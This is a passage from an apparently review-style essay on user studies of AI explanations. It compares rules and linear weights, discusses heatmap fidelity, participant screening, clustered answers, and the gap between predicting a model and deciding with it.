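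A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the output, but participants had to work out for themselves that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. For one group, the highlighted region matched the peak or valley exactly. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways until it overlapped the correct region by 85%, 70% or 55%. An overlap of 70% corresponds to a shift of only 9 points.

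Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the classifier's output for 20 more without feedback. They saw a heatmap with every curve. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap | People | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | People who described the classifier's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0 | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 17 |
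| 70% | 50 | 54.4 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, with a 95% interval from 7 to 22 points. The 6.6-point difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues ruled out a further drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which additional errors do little harm.

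A simpler reading is that accuracy was already too close to chance to fall much further. At 70% overlap, participants were only 4.4 points above chance, so a further drop of 10 points would have taken them well below it. The data also fit a steady decline that stops at chance.

Of the 51 participants who saw an exact heatmap, 23 got at least 80% of the test items right, while many others stayed near chance. Shifting the heatmap mainly reduced the number of people who did well. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

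The loss of about 15 points is larger than the 6-point gap between LIME and anchors on income records in 2020, and about the same as the 13-point gap between rules and weights on mushrooms in 2026. Differences in explanation quality could therefore be large enough to account for an apparent difference between forms of explanation. But the comparison is loose, because nobody knows how overlap on a curve translates into the fidelity of a LIME list or the precision of an anchor, and because a heatmap lacks the signs and totals of a weight list.

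The 2026 comparison of trees and weights deals best with the problem of unequal agreement with the classifier. It matched both forms to the classifier on 90% of the test records, so unequal agreement can't explain the gap on mushrooms. On ordinary records, though, one form may fit the classifier better than the other, and someone choosing an explanation program would want to benefit from that. So although the matched test shows which form people find easier to use, an unmatched test is closer to showing which program would serve them better.

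Another approach is to keep the content fixed and vary only the display, as Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) did for weights in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. In two experiments with 546 people, they showed SHAP values as bar charts, as waterfall plots, which stack the contributions end to end, or as force plots, which push them against each other from two sides. People understood bar charts and waterfall plots equally well, although the questions tested the additivity that waterfall plots emphasize. They seemed to understand force plots less well.

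Researchers could do the same for rules and weights by using a classifier that both can describe exactly. Suppose a classifier outputs "high" whenever at least two of three conditions hold. Three rules with two conditions each describe it completely, and so does a list that gives one point per condition and requires two points for "high". Any difference in people's predictions would come from the form of the explanation. This example needs three rules but only one list, so a fair test would also include classifiers that a single rule describes more simply than a list does.

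### Students and people who pass the quiz

The students in the 2018 and 2020 studies all had some technical training, which Hase and Bansal required because their explanations involved probabilities and approximations. These students are probably better than most people at adding up weights, but they may also be better at recognizing where a rule stops applying, so it's unclear which form of explanation their training favours.

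The 2026 study recruited from a broader population but excluded 47% of its recruits for failing questions about the display and the explanations. Its results apply to people who can read these explanations after a short tutorial. If a bank or hospital gave the same explanations to all its staff, many might not understand them as well, and average accuracy would be lower.

Screening participants with a quiz can also bias the comparison if one form is harder to learn. Suppose half the recruits are good with numbers and would score 80% with either form, while the rest would score 60%. If everyone passes a quiz on rules but only those good with numbers pass a quiz on weights, the rules group will average 70% and the weights group 80%, although neither form is better.

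Experimenters can make exclusions equally strict for both groups by giving everyone the same quiz before assigning them. Baer and colleagues screened people before assignment. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked about both forms of explanation, so their exclusions were equally strict if every recruit answered all the questions. Hase and Bansal instead quizzed each participant on their own explanation method. Only two people failed, but even one person matters in groups of three or four.

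The 930 online participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment had to pass only two checks, solving an addition problem and saying they had tried, but they still did better with a tree than with a weighted sum. This is some evidence that the advantage of rules in simple, visible tasks doesn't depend on a specialist audience or a strict quiz. No study gives similar evidence for the advantage of weights in editing.

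### Many answers from few people

Someone who has grasped an explanation tends to get most items right, and someone who hasn't tends to guess. A hundred answers from four people therefore say less about people in general than a hundred answers from a hundred people. The standard correction is

effective number of answers = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of answers, m is the number from each person, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. If ρ is 0, every answer counts in full. If ρ is 1, each person's answers are all alike, and the effective number is just the number of people.

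In Baer and colleagues' study, the scores of the 51 people shown exact heatmaps had a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If they had all had the same 69% chance of getting each item right, luck would have produced a standard deviation of only about 10.3 points. The difference implies that ρ was about 0.22, so the group's 1,020 answers carried about as much information as 194 independent ones. ρ is largest when an explanation works for some people but not others. It was about 0.09 in the group with 85% overlap and close to zero in the two groups near chance.

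The next table shows the formula's results for one group from each main study, assuming four people in the 2020 group and 57 in the 2026 group.

| Group | Answers | Answers per person | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, one explanation, one table | 130 | 10 | 68 | 46 |
| 2020, LIME on income records | 179 | 45 | 33 | 18 |
| 2026, one form on one data set, explanation in view | 1,140 | 20 | 393 | 238 |

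The 2018 figures count "I don't know" as an answer, so the precision scores are based on even fewer responses. The table's 2020 figures are somewhat too pessimistic because Hase and Bansal measured how much each person improved on the same items, which removes lasting differences in ability. The explanation still helped some people more than others, and that variation is hard to estimate from four people.

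When a study has few participants, it is easy to mistake a difference between people for a difference between forms of explanation. Collaris and colleagues calculated that they needed about 288 people, or 96 per display, to detect a medium-sized difference among three displays. In the 2018 study, 13 students used each form on each table.

Answers about the same record are also correlated. Suppose 57 people all judge the same 20 records, and the correlation ρ between two answers about one record is 0.1. Their 1,140 answers give about as much information as 173 independent ones. Doubling the number of people raises this only to 185, and adding more people can never raise it above 20 / 0.1 = 200. Beyond a certain point, an experiment needs more records instead of more participants.

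If both groups see the same records, those that are hard with both forms don't bias the comparison, but those that happen to suit one form still do. For example, the LIME list for the "bittersweet" review pointed firmly to the wrong answer, so that review would count against weights every time someone answered it.

The studies account for clustering to different degrees. Hase and Bansal's bootstrap accounted for variation between both people and items, and they acknowledge that giving everyone the same items widened their intervals. Bin Rawshan and colleagues' statistical model accounted for differences between participants, but they describe no similar term for records. If their participants judged the same records, the p-values apply to new people judging those records and may be too small for new records.

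Data sets form clusters too. The three studies used only six sources of data between them, and adding participants can't make up for that.

### Which records the experimenters explain

Local explanations vary between records, so the choice of record can affect a study's result. The anchor for the separated woman covers 18% of inputs, while the one for never-married state employees covers 1.5%. In a test of ten random records, the first would apply to 1.8 on average and the second to 0.15. A researcher who explained only one of these records could conclude that anchors are useful or that they aren't, depending on which record it was.

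LIME lists are probably as sensitive to this choice, which would explain why, in 2018, precision rose after a second list on one table and fell on the other.

Collaris and colleagues explained a model's predictions for only two houses, picked at random. They swapped the order for half the participants so that neither display always appeared with the easier house. This makes the comparison fair for those two houses, but it doesn't show whether the result holds for others. Drawing a new house for each participant would test that better, because differences between houses would average out.

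Whether a study equalises the number of explanations or the reading time could also change the ranking of rules and weights. Hase and Bansal gave each group 16 explained examples, but they note that one could give each group the same reading time instead. On the income data in 2018, students with one anchor took less than half as long per prediction as students with one LIME list. If reading times differ in the same proportion, a person can study about two anchors in the time one LIME list takes, and the second anchor would extend the coverage. Equal numbers would therefore favour weights more than equal times would.

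Choosing explanations for their joint coverage partly solves the problem, though neither human study of anchors clearly tested this. The 2026 global explanations avoid the problem because there is only one tree or list to show.

### Small tables and single sentences

The income records have twelve attributes, the wine and mushroom records have six, and the film reviews are single sentences. Participants can take in inputs this small at a glance. Bin Rawshan and colleagues point out that tables remain common in healthcare and finance, and that low-dimensional tasks let people without special training take part. The results may carry over quite well to a short loan application.

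The findings carry over less well to text, where any particular word is rare. If an anchor consists of two words that each appear in 2% of reviews, independently of each other, it covers only one review in 2,500. LIME has a similar problem. If its list has five equally rare words, about 90% of new reviews contain none of them, and the total for those reviews is just the baseline. Testing either kind of explanation on random reviews would mostly measure what participants do without a relevant explanation.

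A longer document is more likely to contain the listed words, but five words describe a smaller part of it. Listing more words would make the weights harder to add up, and adding conditions to an anchor would make it apply to even fewer cases. The existing studies can't show whether longer documents would hurt rules or linear weights more.

Images raise a different difficulty, because a reader can't check one photograph's rule on another photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues' anchor for a photograph of a beagle is a set of patches from that photograph. When the program pasted those patches into other scenes, the classifier still predicted "beagle", even for a dog that appeared to be underwater. This reveals something surprising about the classifier, but other photographs won't contain the same patches. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations can't be used to compare images. In their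 user study, they avoided the problem by keeping the image fixed and changing the question.

Larger inputs may also make the explanation harder to interpret. When Baer and colleagues asked participants what pattern the classifier used, 23 of the 200 mentioned only the highlighted areas, not the curve. They seem to have paid attention to the explanation without connecting it to the input. This mistake is much less likely in a six-row table that shows each weight beside its attribute.

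### Predicting a model and using it well

In all three studies, participants tried to predict a model's output. In practice, people usually see the output and have to decide what to do about it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether the two tasks favour the same explanations.

Participants in one study saw 24 photographs of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four plates the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

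In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw each plate's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, participants saw the AI's answer and an explanation, then judged the plate themselves. People trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates when predicting the AI, but explanations that listed ingredients when making the decision themselves. In the decision task, they recognized the AI's errors better with similar plates, even though they trusted those explanations less.

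Buçinca and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. People must study the explanation to predict an AI's output, but they can ignore it when judging a plate of food. This could matter for rules and weights, because a weight list that people can use when an experimenter makes them do the arithmetic may not help them if they skip the arithmetic at work. A short rule takes less effort to read, but people may accept it without asking whether the output is right.

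The experiment provides only indirect evidence about rules and linear weights. The researchers describe the ingredient lists as supporting reasoning from general rules, but the lists had no if-then conditions, and neither type of explanation used weights. The reversal concerned trust and preference, which predict accuracy poorly, as Hase and Bansal also found. In the prediction task, participants saw an explanation of the same plate they were asked about. The 2018 and 2020 studies avoided this in their forward tests.

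In their third study, Buçinca and colleagues had people explain their reasoning aloud and found that doing so may lead people to put in more effort than they otherwise would. This is a concern for the 2026 comparison because Bin Rawshan and colleagues identified the seven strategies from interviews of this type. Demanding strategies, such as approximate calculation, may be rarer when people work silently.

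Baer and colleagues defend prediction tests as a minimum requirement, arguing that an explanation is unlikely to improve people's decisions in practice if it can't help them predict a model in a simple, controlled task. This is plausible when good decisions depend on knowing how the model generally behaves, but people can sometimes catch an error without being able to predict the model. In one item from the food experiment, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the photograph with the supposedly similar plates could see the mistake and reject the answer. A rule or weight list could help in the same way by showing that an output depended on an attribute that should be irrelevant.

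Correct predictions also don't guarantee that people know what the model is doing. Of the 23 participants who scored at least 80% with exact heatmaps, 12 described the classifier's rule correctly, nine described a different pattern, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule but lacked the words for it, since a shape on an unlabelled curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to associate certain shapes with certain answers, which would work only while new curves resembled the old ones.

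How much this weakens the studies depends on what the explanation is for. A loan officer who wants to tell an applicant how the model will respond to a longer repayment period has to predict the model's output, so forward and counterfactual tests measure the skill she needs. If she has to decide whether to overrule the model, she needs to recognize its mistakes. Cau and Spano's loan experiment tested something close to this second skill, and neither anchors nor SHAP weights clearly helped.
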